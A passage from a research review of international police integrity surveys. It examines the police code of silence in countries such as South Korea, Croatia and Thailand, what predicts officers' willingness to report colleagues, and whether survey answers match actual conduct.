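| Slovenia | 72.3 | 73.0 | 44.3 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
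| Croatia | 48.3 | 65.0 | 32.9 | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| Armenia | 54.9 | 41.3 | 33.9 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Thailand | 56.1 | 14.8 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 80.8 |
| South Korea | 31.6 | 6.3 | 17.0 | 27.6 | 30.5 |
| Russia | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 1.9 |

Across the ten countries, officers were generally more willing to report a colleague's theft where more of them expected the thief to be dismissed, although one might expect the threat to his job to keep them quiet. The four countries with the largest shares of officers expecting dismissal (Estonia, Slovenia, Australia and the United States) were also the four where officers were most willing to report the theft, and the rank correlation over all ten is about 0.83. Agency 2 and Agency 23 differed in the same way. This does not show that dismissals encourage reporting, because a force that takes theft seriously will probably have both.

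Russia's place at the bottom deserves little weight because only 106 Russian officers took part and their answers are strangely uniform. An average of 1.00 for the drunk-driving cover-up means that nearly all of them chose "definitely not". About 99 percent thought an officer who took free meals should receive no discipline, yet 98 percent expected him to receive some. They rated the unjustified shooting at 4.46 for seriousness, but all of them thought it deserved no discipline.

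Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld interpret these answers as evidence of a police culture that protects even serious misconduct, in a country where corruption is widespread. They may be right, but a hundred people answering separately seldom agree so completely. The officers may have agreed on their answers beforehand, or someone may have recorded them incorrectly.

### South Korea: reform aimed at corruption

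The South Korean police served military and authoritarian governments until the late 1980s. Officers tortured and killed a student while investigating an antigovernment organization, and the public outcry eventually led to reform. The "Grand Reform" under police chief Mooyoung Lee aimed to reduce corruption by improving pay and working conditions. It also gave every police department an inspection office that reports to national headquarters instead of the local chief.

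In the Korean chapter of Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld's volume, Wook Kang and Kutnjak Ivković argue that the reform largely ignored excessive force, and that officers' answers reflect this. In 2009 they surveyed officers attending classes at two police training institutions. The officers rated theft and kickbacks most serious, at 4.77 and 4.68, and the unjustified shooting least serious of the 11 cases, at 3.34, below free meals. Only about 40 percent recognized that the shooting violated official rules, and 23 percent expected no discipline for it.

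The code of silence was not strongest for the case officers considered least serious. They were least willing to report verbal abuse of a motorist (2.05) and the punch to the handcuffed prisoner (2.20). Their willingness to report the shooting, which they considered the least serious case, averaged 3.20, second only to the theft.

This one scenario accounts for most of the mismatch between seriousness and reporting in the Korean answers. The rank correlation between the two is 0.545 over all 11 scenarios, much weaker than in most countries, but rises to about 0.94 without the shooting. A likely reason is that a death will bring an investigation whatever the witnesses do, so an officer who says nothing risks his own career, while a punch in a cell corridor may never be noticed.

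The reform can explain only part of this, because officers in Croatia and Armenia, which had no Grand Reform, were also very reluctant to report the punch. It ranks second from the bottom in both countries. The low rating for the shooting is more unusual. In the other nine countries, only Thai officers rated it below 4, and even they ranked six cases as less serious. Without answers to the same questions from before the reform, nobody can tell whether Korean officers became less tolerant of corruption or had always minded it more than violence.

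Discipline gave Korean officers little reason to think that their agency objected to violence. In 2008 the Korean police received 16,859 citizen complaints about all kinds of misconduct and upheld 17 percent. In 96 percent of the upheld cases, the officer received a verbal reprimand, which the police disciplinary code does not list as a penalty. Inspections led to more severe penalties, and the police dismissed almost a quarter of the 801 officers they formally disciplined that year.

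An earlier Korean survey suggests that answers depend on how the question is asked. In 2002, Lee asked 600 officers whether a code of silence existed among the Korean police, and about 60 percent said it did not. In the 2009 survey, officers rated their willingness to report a colleague in specific scenarios, and only the theft scenario averaged much above the middle of the scale. The two surveys questioned different officers, but it is probably easier to deny that a code exists than to say, case by case, that one would report a colleague.

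### Croatia: less silence, the same disapproval

Croatia is the best case for seeing whether the code of silence can change, because researchers surveyed its officers in both 1995 and 2008. For *The Croatian police, police integrity, and transition toward democratic policing*, Kutnjak Ivković (2009) surveyed a random sample of 811 officers at the end of 2008. These officers expected more severe discipline than the 1995 officers had, and their code of silence appeared to be weaker. Their views of how serious the misconduct in the scenarios was had changed much less.

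Croatian officers thought theft was worse than accepting a free meal in 1995, and they still thought so 13 years later. They seem to have become more willing to speak up about misconduct they already disapproved of. If so, the code of silence can weaken without much change in officers' moral opinions, as one would expect if much of the silence comes from fear or loyalty.

The two surveys are not fully comparable. They questioned different samples of officers rather than following the same individuals over time. The second survey also used the newer questionnaire, which replaced the theft of a watch with the theft of a pocketknife and the punching of a car thief with other cases of force, so only some of the scenarios can show a trend. By 2008 officers may also have learned which answers their superiors wanted.

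The cause of the change since 1995 is also uncertain. The war had ended, a new police law had come into force, and from 2003 the ministry had introduced community policing, which assigns officers permanently to an area and expects them to build partnerships with its residents. Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues looked for a link between community policing and integrity among 1,315 Croatian officers surveyed in 2008 and 2009. Community policing officers, about a quarter of the sample, rarely differed from the others in how seriously they viewed misconduct. This does not rule out community policing as a cause, because the analysis covered seriousness and the change was mainly in reporting.

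The code of silence persisted. In the ten-country volume, Croatian officers' average score for reporting was only 2.43 for the drunk-driving cover-up and 2.49 for the blow to the prisoner.

### Thailand: officers misjudge their colleagues

Thai officers gave some of the most lenient answers in the ten-country survey. They rated the seriousness of accepting free meals at 1.42, and only 3 percent thought it broke an official rule. Their average of 1.26 for reporting it is lower than Russia's, but nearly all of them saw nothing to report, so calling this a code of silence would be misleading. The kickback case is more troubling because only about a quarter recognized it as a violation, and 3 percent expected dismissal for it.

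They judged theft quite differently. About 92 percent called it a violation, and their willingness to report it averaged 4.27.

In ten of the 11 scenarios, Thai officers rated their own willingness to report misconduct at least half a point higher than they rated their colleagues'. Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld treat a gap of that size as large enough to matter. The exception must be the free meals, where the officers' own average was too near the bottom of the scale to allow a half-point gap. South Africa had seven such gaps, Slovenia five and Croatia two, all in the same direction. Armenia, Australia, Estonia, South Korea and the United States had none.

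Thai officers, however, saw no gap of that size in any scenario between how serious they and their colleagues considered the misconduct. They believed their colleagues shared their view of it but would not act on that view.

Like the American officers who rated themselves above their colleagues, the Thai officers may have exaggerated their own readiness to report misconduct or underestimated their colleagues' readiness. We can't tell which from the survey, but if they exaggerated, the code is stronger than the table suggests. Selection bias is unlikely to explain the difference, because the sample was representative and 94 percent of the officers approached took part.

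### What national corruption adds

The theory of police integrity holds that the surrounding society affects how police behave. Comparing countries' positions on the Corruption Perceptions Index with their officers' survey answers gives this only weak support, because the countries differ in many other ways. *A comparative study of the police code of silence* (Kutnjak Ivković, 2020) tested the idea with statistical models that estimate how closely each factor is associated with an officer's willingness to report misconduct when the other factors are held constant. The models used answers from 3,736 officers: 856 in Australia, 966 in Croatia, 871 in South Africa, 379 in South Korea and 664 in the United States.

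Officers' answers depended on how willing they thought their colleagues were to report, how serious they thought the misconduct was, what discipline they expected, and whether they were supervisors. The country's corruption score and the percentage of its citizens who are not religious remained significant after accounting for these. Kutnjak Ivković still identifies expected peer reporting as the key variable, and recommends that chiefs who want to weaken the code begin with what officers believe about their colleagues. If the Thai officers do underestimate their colleagues' willingness to report, telling them the survey results might help.

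National corruption scores thus add something, but the models cannot reliably estimate how much, because the thousands of officers come from only five countries, each with one score. Any other difference between the countries, such as the law on reporting or how researchers found respondents, could produce the same result. One unusual country can also change the result. South Africa, for example, has long scored well below the United States on the index, yet its officers were on average slightly more willing to report.

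The importance of colleagues may also be somewhat overstated. Each officer answered both reporting questions one after the other, and people who intend to stay silent have a motive to believe that everyone else would too. Officers' own intentions may therefore partly shape what they expect colleagues to do, so changing those expectations might achieve less than the models imply.

### Whether countries can be ranked

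Several differences between the surveys make it hard to rank countries by their averages, though translation is probably the least important. Native speakers translated the questionnaire and translated it back as a check, and local police usually reviewed the wording. Some scenarios still had to change. Armenia's regular police do not handle traffic, so a group of young activists replaced the abused motorist. The Australian version of the warrant scenario added that the officer had not told other police where his friend was, which makes the officer look worse. Russian police hand over arrested people almost at once, so the researchers left out the blow to the prisoner.

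Differences in who answered the surveys are a harder problem. Croatia and Thailand had representative samples. The Armenian respondents came from a single region, the Australians from two agencies, and the Americans from 11 agencies in which only 37 percent of officers responded. South Korea and South Africa used convenience samples. About 73 percent of respondents in Slovenia were supervisors, compared with 10 percent in South Korea. Since supervisors and line officers differ in their willingness to report misconduct, the difference between these two countries' results partly reflects rank.

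The disciplinary systems also differ. The Armenian questionnaire offered seven penalties and the Korean one four, and some countries fine officers where others demote them. To compare the answers, Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld had to sort them into no discipline, dismissal, and everything in between, so a verbal reprimand and a demotion count as the same response.

Duties to report also vary. Most Australian jurisdictions require officers to report misconduct, so an officer there who answers "definitely not" when asked if he would report a colleague admits he would break a rule. This may be why Australia ranks highest in stated willingness to report. The rule may make officers report more, or it may only make them more careful about what they tell researchers.

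Fear of exposure could distort the results differently across countries. Officers who doubt that their answers are anonymous will probably say what their superiors want to hear, so a police force where this fear is common may look more honest than it is. In South Korea, the researchers excluded 41 people, or 11 percent, who either said at the end of the survey that they had not answered truthfully or left that question blank, but others may have falsely said that their answers were truthful.

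People in some countries also choose the ends of a five-point scale more often than people in others. This difference could push every Korean average toward the middle even if Korean officers would act no differently from officers elsewhere. It would not change how a country's officers rank the scenarios, which is one reason to trust the ranking that countries share more than the gaps between national averages.

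Some of those gaps are still too large to dismiss easily. Willingness to report the kickback averaged 4.69 in Australia and 2.35 in Thailand, and the Thai answers about rules and discipline also suggest a stronger code there. A difference of a tenth or two between neighbours in the table is not meaningful. A country's rank can also change from one survey to the next. The 2004 volume named South Africa among the five countries with the strongest codes, but in the ten-country survey its officers have the second-highest average willingness to report. The code may have weakened, or a convenience sample may have reached unusually willing officers. The South African chapter, which uses the same figures, still describes the code there as rather strong.

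## What distinguishes officers who would report from those who would not

Officers in the same department, under the same chief and rules, often differ in whether they would report a colleague. Researchers study these differences with regression models like those in the five-country study. The models relate an officer's willingness to report, usually reduced to yes or no, mostly to that officer's other answers on the questionnaire.

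Holding other factors constant matters because the factors overlap. Supervisors may be more willing to report than line officers, for example, but they may also take misconduct more seriously. A regression estimates how much rank adds by comparing supervisors with line officers who rate the misconduct equally serious. The result is still only a correlation, because officers' opinions may shape their willingness to report, or their willingness may shape their opinions.

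### Expected peer reporting

*Decoding the Code of Silence* (Kutnjak Ivković, Haberfeld and Peacock, 2018) analyzed answers from 604 officers in 11 American agencies, collected in 2013 and 2014 as part of the ten-country survey. The factor most strongly associated with silence was the belief that other officers would not report. Officers were also more likely to stay silent if they considered the misconduct less serious or expected milder discipline.

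*A Comparative Perspective on the Code of Silence and the Related Factors*, a presentation by the same researchers, Kutnjak Ivković, Haberfeld and Peacock, gives detailed figures for one scenario, in which an officer punches a handcuffed prisoner in the kidney. The results are given as odds ratios. The odds of reporting are the chance that an officer would report divided by the chance that he would not, so an 80 percent chance means odds of 4. An odds ratio of 2 means that a factor doubles the odds.

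Odds ratios are hard to picture, so the last column of the table applies them to an imaginary line officer. He considers the punch serious, knows it breaks the rules, expects a fair penalty short of dismissal, and believes his colleagues would not report it. Under the model, he has about a 40 percent chance of saying he would report. Each row shows the chance after changing one thing about him.

| Change | Odds ratio for reporting | His chance of saying he would report |
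|---|---|---|
| He believes colleagues would report | 96.2 | 98% |
| He is a supervisor | 8.8 | 86% |
| He does not consider the punch serious | 0.19 | 11% |
| He thinks the expected discipline is too harsh | 0.14 | 9% |

(The percentages follow from the published coefficients, on the assumption that the researchers reduced each answer to yes or no, as the size of the figures suggests. They report the third ratio the other way round, as 5.3 for officers who do consider the punch serious.)

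The figure of 96 is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 39 to 240. But even 39 is well above 26, the approximate top of the interval for supervisory rank. Officers who believed their colleagues would report were also more willing to report in the other three scenarios about force.

*Police Code of Silence in Times of Change* (Kutnjak Ivković, Maskály and colleagues, 2022) reports the same result from a smaller study of one medium-sized city department in the American South. The 148 officers in the study answered a third version of the questionnaire, with 12 scenarios covering conduct that the earlier versions left out, such as padding an overtime claim or spreading a rumor about a supervisor's daughter. In all 12, officers who thought their colleagues would not report were more likely to say they would not report either.

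An officer might have good reasons to care whether his colleagues would report misconduct. If he reports alone, they may shun him. The book describes a 2000 survey by Weisburd and Greenspan of more than 900 officers in 121 American agencies, most of whom agreed that an officer who reported misconduct would get the cold shoulder from colleagues. If others are likely to report, silence becomes dangerous because investigators may ask him why he said nothing. When Los Angeles police beat the motorist Rodney King in 1991, 23 officers from two agencies were at the scene and none of them reported it. An officer who did would have had to accuse those who struck King and expose all the others who had kept quiet.

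### Seriousness, rules and rank

The most consistent factor after expected peer reporting was how serious officers considered the misconduct. It was significant in all four force scenarios in the survey of 604 officers, and the 2022 book found a strong link across different kinds of misconduct.

Knowing the rules seems to matter less, perhaps because officers who know a rule may also know that nobody around them enforces it. In the 2022 book, recognizing that the conduct broke an official rule had no clear link with silence in about half of the scenarios, and no link in the four force scenarios once the model included the other answers. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues found in a 2019 Belgian study, cited in the book, that familiarity with the rules was related to reporting only through what officers expected of their colleagues.

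Rules may matter more for conduct that some officers do not recognize as misconduct. In *Is the blue wall of silence a fallacy in cases of police sexual misconduct?*, Sweeting, Cole and Hills gave 382 English officers eight scenarios that ranged from sexual remarks to relationships with vulnerable members of the public. Officers were more likely to say they would report conduct when they saw it as a breach of the police Code of Ethics. But officers who call something a breach probably also consider it more serious, so the effects of these two judgments are hard to separate.

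Supervisors are generally more willing to report than line officers. This is partly to be expected, since reporting a subordinate is part of a sergeant's job, while a patrol officer who reports his partner is reporting a peer. But according to *Does discipline fairness matter for the police code of silence?* (2016), which uses the same 604 officers, the two groups gave the most similar answers on the scenarios they rated most serious.

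In the force scenarios, rank mattered for the punch and for an officer who insults a speeding motorist. It made no significant difference for the unjustified shooting, or for a sergeant who stands by while his officers repeatedly strike and kick an arrested man. In that last case, a sergeant who reports the culprit is informing on a peer.

*Police officer integrity* (2016) found that both personal and organizational factors were related to willingness to report subordinates among 553 ranking officers attending a management course in Texas, and that the strength of these relationships varied with the seriousness of the act. Most studies find that length of service makes little difference once they account for officers' opinions. The few that include gender mostly find no link, though Schuck and Rabe-Hemp's *Breaking the Code of Silence* (2022) found that female recruits were less inclined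 than male recruits to stay silent about physical violence.

### Fair discipline

In 1998, Klockars and Kutnjak Ivković proposed three models of how the fairness of discipline might relate to the code of silence. In the deterrence model, harsher discipline weakens the code. In the indifference model, officers' views of the penalty do not affect the code. In the simple justice model, the code is weakest when officers consider the penalty fair, because they do not want to expose a colleague to undeserved punishment.

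*Does discipline fairness matter for the police code of silence?* reports that American officers who considered the expected discipline too harsh were more likely to stay silent than those who considered it fair, which fits the simple justice model. Officers who considered it too lenient were no more or less likely to stay silent than those who considered it fair, which fits the indifference model.

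The shooting was an exception. The regression shows no link between harshness and willingness to report, and officers who thought the discipline too lenient were more willing to report. Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues label this case deterrence, but their deterrence model would predict that these officers are less willing.

These findings seem to support lighter penalties, and the 2016 article warns supervisors that discipline their officers consider too harsh may strengthen the code. But the way researchers calculate fairness weakens that inference. The regressions compare officers who expect roughly the same discipline, so those who differ on fairness do so mostly because they disagree about what the culprit deserves. The officers who call the discipline too harsh are therefore mostly those who judge the act more leniently, and we would expect them to be less willing to report it. The models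 also include seriousness, but a single rating won't capture everything an officer thinks about the act. If a chief cut the penalty, these officers might still not consider the matter worth reporting.

The results from the single department also don't fit the simple justice model well. Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues conclude in the 2022 book that officers who find discipline too harsh may be more willing to keep silent. But the two odds ratios they quote for keeping silent are 0.49 for accepting free gifts and 0.45 for a supervisor who trades days off for personal errands, which means that officers who found the discipline too harsh had lower odds of keeping silent. In about half of the scenarios, officers who found discipline too lenient were also less likely to keep silent than those who found it fair.

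According to the book, officers who expected a penalty milder than dismissal for theft from a burglary scene or the unjustified shooting were less willing to report it. For the other kinds of misconduct, officers who expected dismissal were more likely to stay silent than those who expected a milder penalty. Few officers would want a colleague to be dismissed for taking a sick day he was not entitled to. This pattern would explain why a high expectation of dismissal for theft went with more reporting of theft in the ten-country survey, but it does not imply that chiefs should threaten dismissal for all misconduct.

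### Fair treatment by the agency

Organizational justice is officers' sense that their agency is fair in the outcomes it gives them, how it makes decisions and how its supervisors speak to them. Supporters argue that officers who feel fairly treated will adopt the agency's standards as their own and need less supervision.

The largest study, *The relationship between organisational justice and police officer attitudes toward misconduct* (Fridell, Maskály and Donner, 2021), supports part of this argument. Among 15,807 officers in 101 agencies, those who felt fairly treated were less supportive of misconduct, partly because they were more committed to their organization. Elements of command and control could strengthen the link, so strict management and fair treatment are not necessarily at odds. *Occupational stress and attitudes toward misconduct* similarly reports that a heavy workload was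 less strongly associated with noble-cause beliefs among officers who felt fairly treated.

But Fridell and colleagues measured what officers think of misconduct, and officers can condemn an act and still not report it, as Agency 23 showed. Their sample is also so large that a statistically significant link could be too weak to matter to a chief.

In the 2022 book, officers who felt fairly treated by their organization (organizational justice) were less likely to keep silent in six of the 12 scenarios and more likely to do so in four, with no significant link in the other two. They were less likely to keep silent in all three corruption scenarios. Yet their odds of keeping silent were nearly three times as high when an officer spreads a false rumor about a supervisor's family (an odds ratio of 2.86) or swears at a colleague (2.77). The ratio was 1.37 for the sergeant who watches a beating.

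Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues suggest that fair treatment may improve officers' own conduct without overcoming the norm against reporting others, which would reconcile their results with those of Fridell and colleagues. Officers who like their workplace may also prefer to settle a shouting match without a formal complaint, and that preference does not show a lack of integrity.

Another explanation is that 148 officers are too few for models with more than a dozen factors. The same models include *self-legitimacy*, an officer's confidence in his own right to exercise authority. Higher self-legitimacy was associated with more silence in seven scenarios and less in four, and for the free gifts the association reversed direction when the researchers added the other factors. For the shooting, even an odds ratio of 4.27 was not statistically significant. These estimates are too unstable to guide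 a chief's decisions about self-legitimacy, and the same caution applies to the book's results on organizational justice.

Schuck and Rabe-Hemp's study gives a further reason for doubt. They followed 654 American recruits through training at several academies and found that the recruits became more attached to the code. This attachment changed along with their views on the seriousness of misconduct, expected discipline, agency policy and the community, but not with their sense of organizational justice. However, recruits have seen little of how a department treats its officers, so the result may not hold for people who have worked in one for years.

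### Whether officers misjudge each other

On average, officers in the 30 American agencies thought they were more willing to report misconduct than their colleagues were. In ten of the 11 scenarios, they also thought they disapproved of the misconduct more. One hypothesis is that officers overestimate each other's tolerance because they see each other keeping quiet and conclude that the others don't mind. Social psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*.

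Weisburd and Greenspan's survey fits the hypothesis. More than 80 percent of their respondents disagreed that the code is an essential part of the mutual trust good policing needs, yet a majority said it was not unusual for officers to keep silent about misconduct. If the hypothesis is right, a chief could weaken the code at little expense by publishing the department's survey results. Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues recommend this for departments where officers overestimate their colleagues' willingness to stay silent.

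The two departments that Klockars and colleagues compared in detail suggest that publishing survey results might help least where the code is strongest. In Agency 2, which had the good reputation, officers rated their own willingness to report an average of 0.35 points above their colleagues' over the 11 scenarios. In Agency 23, where the code was stronger, the average gap was only 0.08. Officers there expected their colleagues to stay silent, and their colleagues' own answers were similar, so publishing the results would mostly have confirmed what officers already believed. The gap in Agency 2 may also partly reflect self-flattery. Two American departments are too few to settle the matter, and in Thailand a large gap went with a fairly strong code.

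In *The code of silence and ethical perceptions*, Porter and Prenzler (2016) used responses from 845 Australian officers to test the hypothesis that officers who would not report misconduct justify their silence by wrongly believing that other officers are even less ethical. They focused on the five scenarios that officers were least likely to report. In these scenarios, a substantial minority knew that the conduct broke policy but still would not report it.

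Contrary to the prediction, these officers knew that they were less likely to report than their colleagues. But they wrongly believed that their colleagues considered the misconduct no more serious than they did. The other officers in the survey rated it significantly more serious.

These officers would not report even though they already expected their colleagues to be more willing to, so it is hard to argue that they are only waiting for others to join them. Learning how seriously their colleagues regard the conduct might affect them more, since they had misjudged that. However, Porter and Prenzler also found that officers in Australia who expected others to report were less likely to stay silent, so expected peer reporting did distinguish between officers there.

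The response scale may partly explain the failed prediction. An officer who answers 1, "definitely not", for himself cannot give his colleagues a lower score, so the officers least willing to report will almost always rate others at or above their own level. Australia is also an unlikely place to find officers who keep silent because they misjudge their colleagues, since its officers said they were more willing to report than those in any other country in the ten-country survey, and they did not rate their colleagues very differently from themselves.

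### Influence, projection or accurate reading

Officers who expect their colleagues to report misconduct could be more willing to report it themselves for three reasons. They may follow what they think their colleagues would do, in which case changing that belief would change their behavior. They may instead be projecting, assuming that their colleagues would do what they would do themselves. Or they may be describing their agency accurately. An officer in a department with a strong code of silence will expect his colleagues to keep silent and will probably do so himself, perhaps because they all fear the same vindictive captain.

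The odds ratio of 96 is so large that there is reason to suspect projection, because few influences on human behavior are that strong and two nearly identical questions could easily produce such a figure.

Comparing agencies does not help much in telling whether officers judge their colleagues accurately or just assume that colleagues think as they do. Officers in Agency 23 were far less willing to report misconduct than officers in Agency 2, and they also expected far less reporting from their colleagues. Either explanation would produce this pattern. If every officer assumed that colleagues would answer as he did, the averages for officers' own willingness and for expected peer reporting would match exactly within each agency, and in Agency 23 they nearly did.

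Studying one agency at a time is more informative. The 148 officers in the 2022 book all worked for the same department, so the question of what most of its officers would do had one correct answer. If they had all judged the department accurately, they would have given the same answer, and their expectations could not have predicted who would keep silent. Yet in every scenario, the officers who expected more silence were more likely to keep silent themselves. Accurate judgment of the whole department cannot explain this, which leaves influence and projection, unless officers were thinking of their own shift or unit when they answered. That is quite possible, given the variation between police districts that Hickman and colleagues found in Philadelphia.

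Separating influence from projection requires a different kind of study, such as one that questions the same officers repeatedly to see whether a change in what they expect of colleagues comes before a change in their own willingness to report. Schuck and Rabe-Hemp used repeated surveys to study how recruits' attitudes to the code develop. Because their design compares each recruit with his or her earlier self, permanent differences between recruits cannot explain the results. It does not fully establish cause and effect, because an instructor or a new group of friends may change both attitudes over the same months.

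An experiment could better test whether officers' expectations of their colleagues affect their own willingness to report. Researchers could give half of a department's officers, chosen at random, the true figures on how many of their colleagues say they would report a theft, and then ask everyone about their own willingness. If expectations influence officers, those who learn that they had underestimated their colleagues should become more willing to report than similar officers who were told nothing. If officers only assume that their colleagues think as they do, the figures should make no difference. A cheaper version would vary the scenario, so that some officers read that a second witness intends to report the theft and others read that he does not. None of the surveys described here varied what officers believed about their colleagues, so they show a strong correlation but leave the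 causal explanation plausible and untested.

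## Whether survey answers match conduct

An officer who tells researchers that he would report a colleague for stealing might not do so. He may not have meant it, or he may have meant it but found that he could not go through with it when the thief was his partner. The survey includes precautions against insincere answers, but a questionnaire can do little about sincere answers that turn out to be wrong.

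### The checks in the first survey

Klockars and colleagues asked only for opinions and promised confidentiality, though they admit that police are naturally suspicious of such promises. They therefore limited personal questions to rank, length of service, assignment and whether the respondent was a supervisor. They left out age, race, gender and ethnicity in case officers feared that these details would identify them. The omission probably mattered little, since Hickman and colleagues found in Philadelphia that demographic differences in willingness to report disappeared once they accounted for officers' cynicism and how serious officers considered the misconduct.

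These precautions work better in large departments than in small ones. A force of 600 may have dozens of patrol officers with eight years' service, while a force of 20 may have only one, who had to hand the form to a liaison officer from the same department.

The questionnaire ended by asking whether most police officers would give their honest opinion and whether the respondent had done so. Of the respondents, 84.4 percent said most officers would, and 97.8 percent said they had themselves. The researchers discarded the answers of the other 2.2 percent, about 70 people.

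The second question is a weak check, because an officer who lied to look good or for fear of exposure has the same reason to say he was honest. It probably identifies mainly people who rushed or joked and don't mind admitting it. The first question is more informative because respondents don't have to admit to being dishonest themselves. About one in six did not say that most officers would be honest. This suggests more doubt among people who know the police than the 2.2 percent figure implies, though it doesn't mean that one in six lied.

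Klockars and colleagues also argue that the discipline questions discourage exaggeration. An officer who wants to impress his superiors may call a free meal more serious than he thinks it is. But he is unlikely to recommend a harsher penalty than he thinks right, because his superiors might believe him and one day apply it to him. This argument is reasonable for the discipline questions but does not apply to the reporting questions, since an officer who never expects to witness a theft loses nothing by claiming he would report one. Yet Agency 2, which had a good reputation, differed most from the scandal-ridden Agency 23 in officers' willingness to report.

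The last argument against manipulation is that it would have made the six paired questions disagree, whereas the 11 scenarios rank in nearly the same order on all of them. But the rankings would also be consistent if everyone shaded their answers in the same direction. If every officer overstated his willingness to report by half a point in every scenario, the averages would rise, but the order of the scenarios, and so the correlation between the rankings, would stay the same.

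Agency 2 and Agency 23 both pass this check easily, although their officers differ greatly in their willingness to report misconduct. The check would therefore miss a distortion as large as that difference. It rules out officers ticking answers at random, and it would probably expose those who exaggerated on one or two scenarios and answered the rest candidly.

If officers everywhere exaggerated their willingness to report misconduct by the same amount, national averages would be too high, but comparisons between agencies would still be accurate. Those comparisons become misleading when officers exaggerate more in some agencies than in others, which could happen where a department has a reputation to protect or where officers have less trust in the promise of confidentiality.

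Some officers may avoid the question instead of exaggerating. In *Police Integrity and Accountability in Philadelphia*, Greene, Piquero and colleagues (2004) gave six of the original scenarios to 499 patrol officers, the same officers whose answers Hickman and colleagues later analyzed. Nearly 89 percent gave the theft of the watch the highest score for seriousness, but 17.8 percent chose the middle of the scale when asked whether they would report it. Some were probably undecided, but others may have been avoiding an answer that would embarrass them or their department. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, so many officers chose "neutral" that Greene and colleagues wondered whether it was simply the safe response.

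In Philadelphia, researchers handed out the survey after roll call, having shown the supervisor in charge a list of the officers selected for it. Only five of the 504 officers refused to take part, which nearly eliminates the self-selection problem that the 30-agency study has. But because their supervisors knew they were taking the survey, the officers may not have felt entirely free to refuse or to answer frankly.

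### Asking officers directly

Klockars and his co-authors chose imaginary cases partly because they believed officers would not answer direct questions about real misconduct. A Finnish study casts doubt on this belief. Kaarianen, Lintonen and colleagues (2008), in *Code of Silence*, gave officers in one urban police unit an anonymous questionnaire listing 16 kinds of conduct and asked whether they knew of an officer who had engaged in any of them. Participation was very high, and officers disclosed their own and their colleagues' misconduct.

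The Finnish officers who saw their management as unfair and partial disclosed more misconduct, which Kaarianen and colleagues describe as somewhat unexpected. Unfair management may lead to more misconduct, or officers may conclude that management is unfair after watching favored colleagues escape punishment. The amount of misconduct may also have been the same, with resentful officers more willing to talk about it. In that case, a researcher who used direct questions to compare departments could easily underestimate misconduct where officers are contented and loyal.

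The Finnish study and the Illinois survey, in which hundreds of officers described what they had seen in the past year, show that direct questions can work. Much may depend on how researchers ask. The experienced officers at the FBI's academy, who had refused to give a single example of corruption in their own agencies, would have had to describe an incident that someone might recognize, whereas the Finnish officers could answer from a list without exposing anyone.

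However, the Finnish result comes from one unit in a country with little corruption, and nobody knows how much the officers left out. Kaarianen and colleagues call for more research on how useful the method is. According to *Why is Studying Police Misconduct So Difficult?*, police misconduct is still "vastly understudied" in Finland, although it leads to about 1,000 complaints a year.

Kaarianen and colleagues also conclude that the code of silence seems weaker than the literature suggests, but their evidence does not go that far. Answering an anonymous survey gets no colleague into trouble, so an officer might answer frankly and still never report misconduct to his sergeant.

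Hickman (2007), in *Validity of Officer Self-Reported Citizen Complaints*, tested direct answers against official files for 440 officers in a large American city department. Officers' answers about whether they had ever been the subject of a citizen complaint matched the department's records in 77 percent of cases. The correlation was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among officers who said how many complaints they had received, 78.5 percent were within one of the official count. Hickman complained that scholars such as Goldstein and Klockars had rejected self-reports on the presumption that police are suspicious people, without data to support it.

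Hickman regards this as general support for self-reports about complaints. The support is fairly good, but almost a quarter of the answers did not match. Some officers may have lied or forgotten, and some files may have been incomplete. An officer has little to gain by denying a complaint that his department already has on file, so his honesty about it is weaker evidence of whether he would admit to a bribe that only he and a motorist know about.

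### Comparing answers with records

Few studies compare officers' attitudes with what they or their colleagues have done, and most do so indirectly. None of the studies described here checked whether officers who had said they would report a theft did so when they saw one.

The Philadelphia project came closest to a large test. Besides the survey, Greene and colleagues obtained the disciplinary and complaint records of 1,935 other officers from 17 recent academy classes. Of these, 30.6 percent had faced departmental discipline, 16.6 percent had drawn a complaint of physical abuse, and 5.4 percent had been involved in a shooting. The researchers could not link individual officers' survey answers to their records, so they averaged the answers in each of the 23 police districts and checked whether officers who worked in districts with worse attitudes had worse records.

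They did this for two general attitude scales, one measuring cynicism about police work and the other measuring agreement with statements such as "Taking care of errands while working is generally O.K." In the most cynical quarter of districts, officers had 1.35 times the odds of having faced discipline (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.69). In the quarter with the weakest ethical attitudes, officers had 1.86 times the odds of involvement in a shooting (1.23 to 2.82). If those districts had a quarter of the officers, about 8 percent of their officers had been involved in a shooting, compared with 4.5 percent elsewhere.

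Greene and colleagues conclude that districts have their own cultures and that these influence misconduct. But a shooting may be justified, and shootings were also more common in districts with high unemployment and child poverty. Dangerous work could produce both the shootings and the attitudes. One table in the published report also probably has the labels for the cynicism and ethics scales swapped, because the averages are about 59 for cynicism and 33 for ethics among individual officers, but the reverse among districts. If the analysis used the swapped labels too, both findings would need a different interpretation.

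Greene and colleagues also averaged the answers to the six scenarios by district and had the disciplinary records for the same districts. They suggest that local culture, as measured by the scenarios, probably plays a part in complaints and discipline, but they do not report testing this. Comparing the district averages with the disciplinary records would have been the most relevant analysis for the police integrity survey.

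Chappell and Piquero, in *Applying social learning theory to police misconduct*, also used a random sample of Philadelphia officers. They examined how officers' attitudes and their perceptions of colleagues' behavior related to citizen complaints, which allows comparison by officer rather than by district. But the measure is still complaints by the public, and an officer with no complaints can still protect a corrupt partner.

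Maskaly, Kutnjak Ivkovich and colleagues compared police integrity survey results from many countries with the Corruption Perceptions Index and an international survey of crime victims. They found fairly robust agreement, though its strength depended on the outside measure. This is useful evidence that the answers are not arbitrary, but it is little evidence of whether the survey can distinguish between two departments in the same country.

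There is also some evidence that officers do report each other. BI Norwegian Business School's *When policemen blow the whistle on their own colleagues* describes a Norwegian study in which police employees reported colleagues who broke the law. Such evidence shows that the code is not absolute, but to compare it with survey answers, researchers would also need to know how often officers saw an offense and said nothing, and there are no records of those cases.

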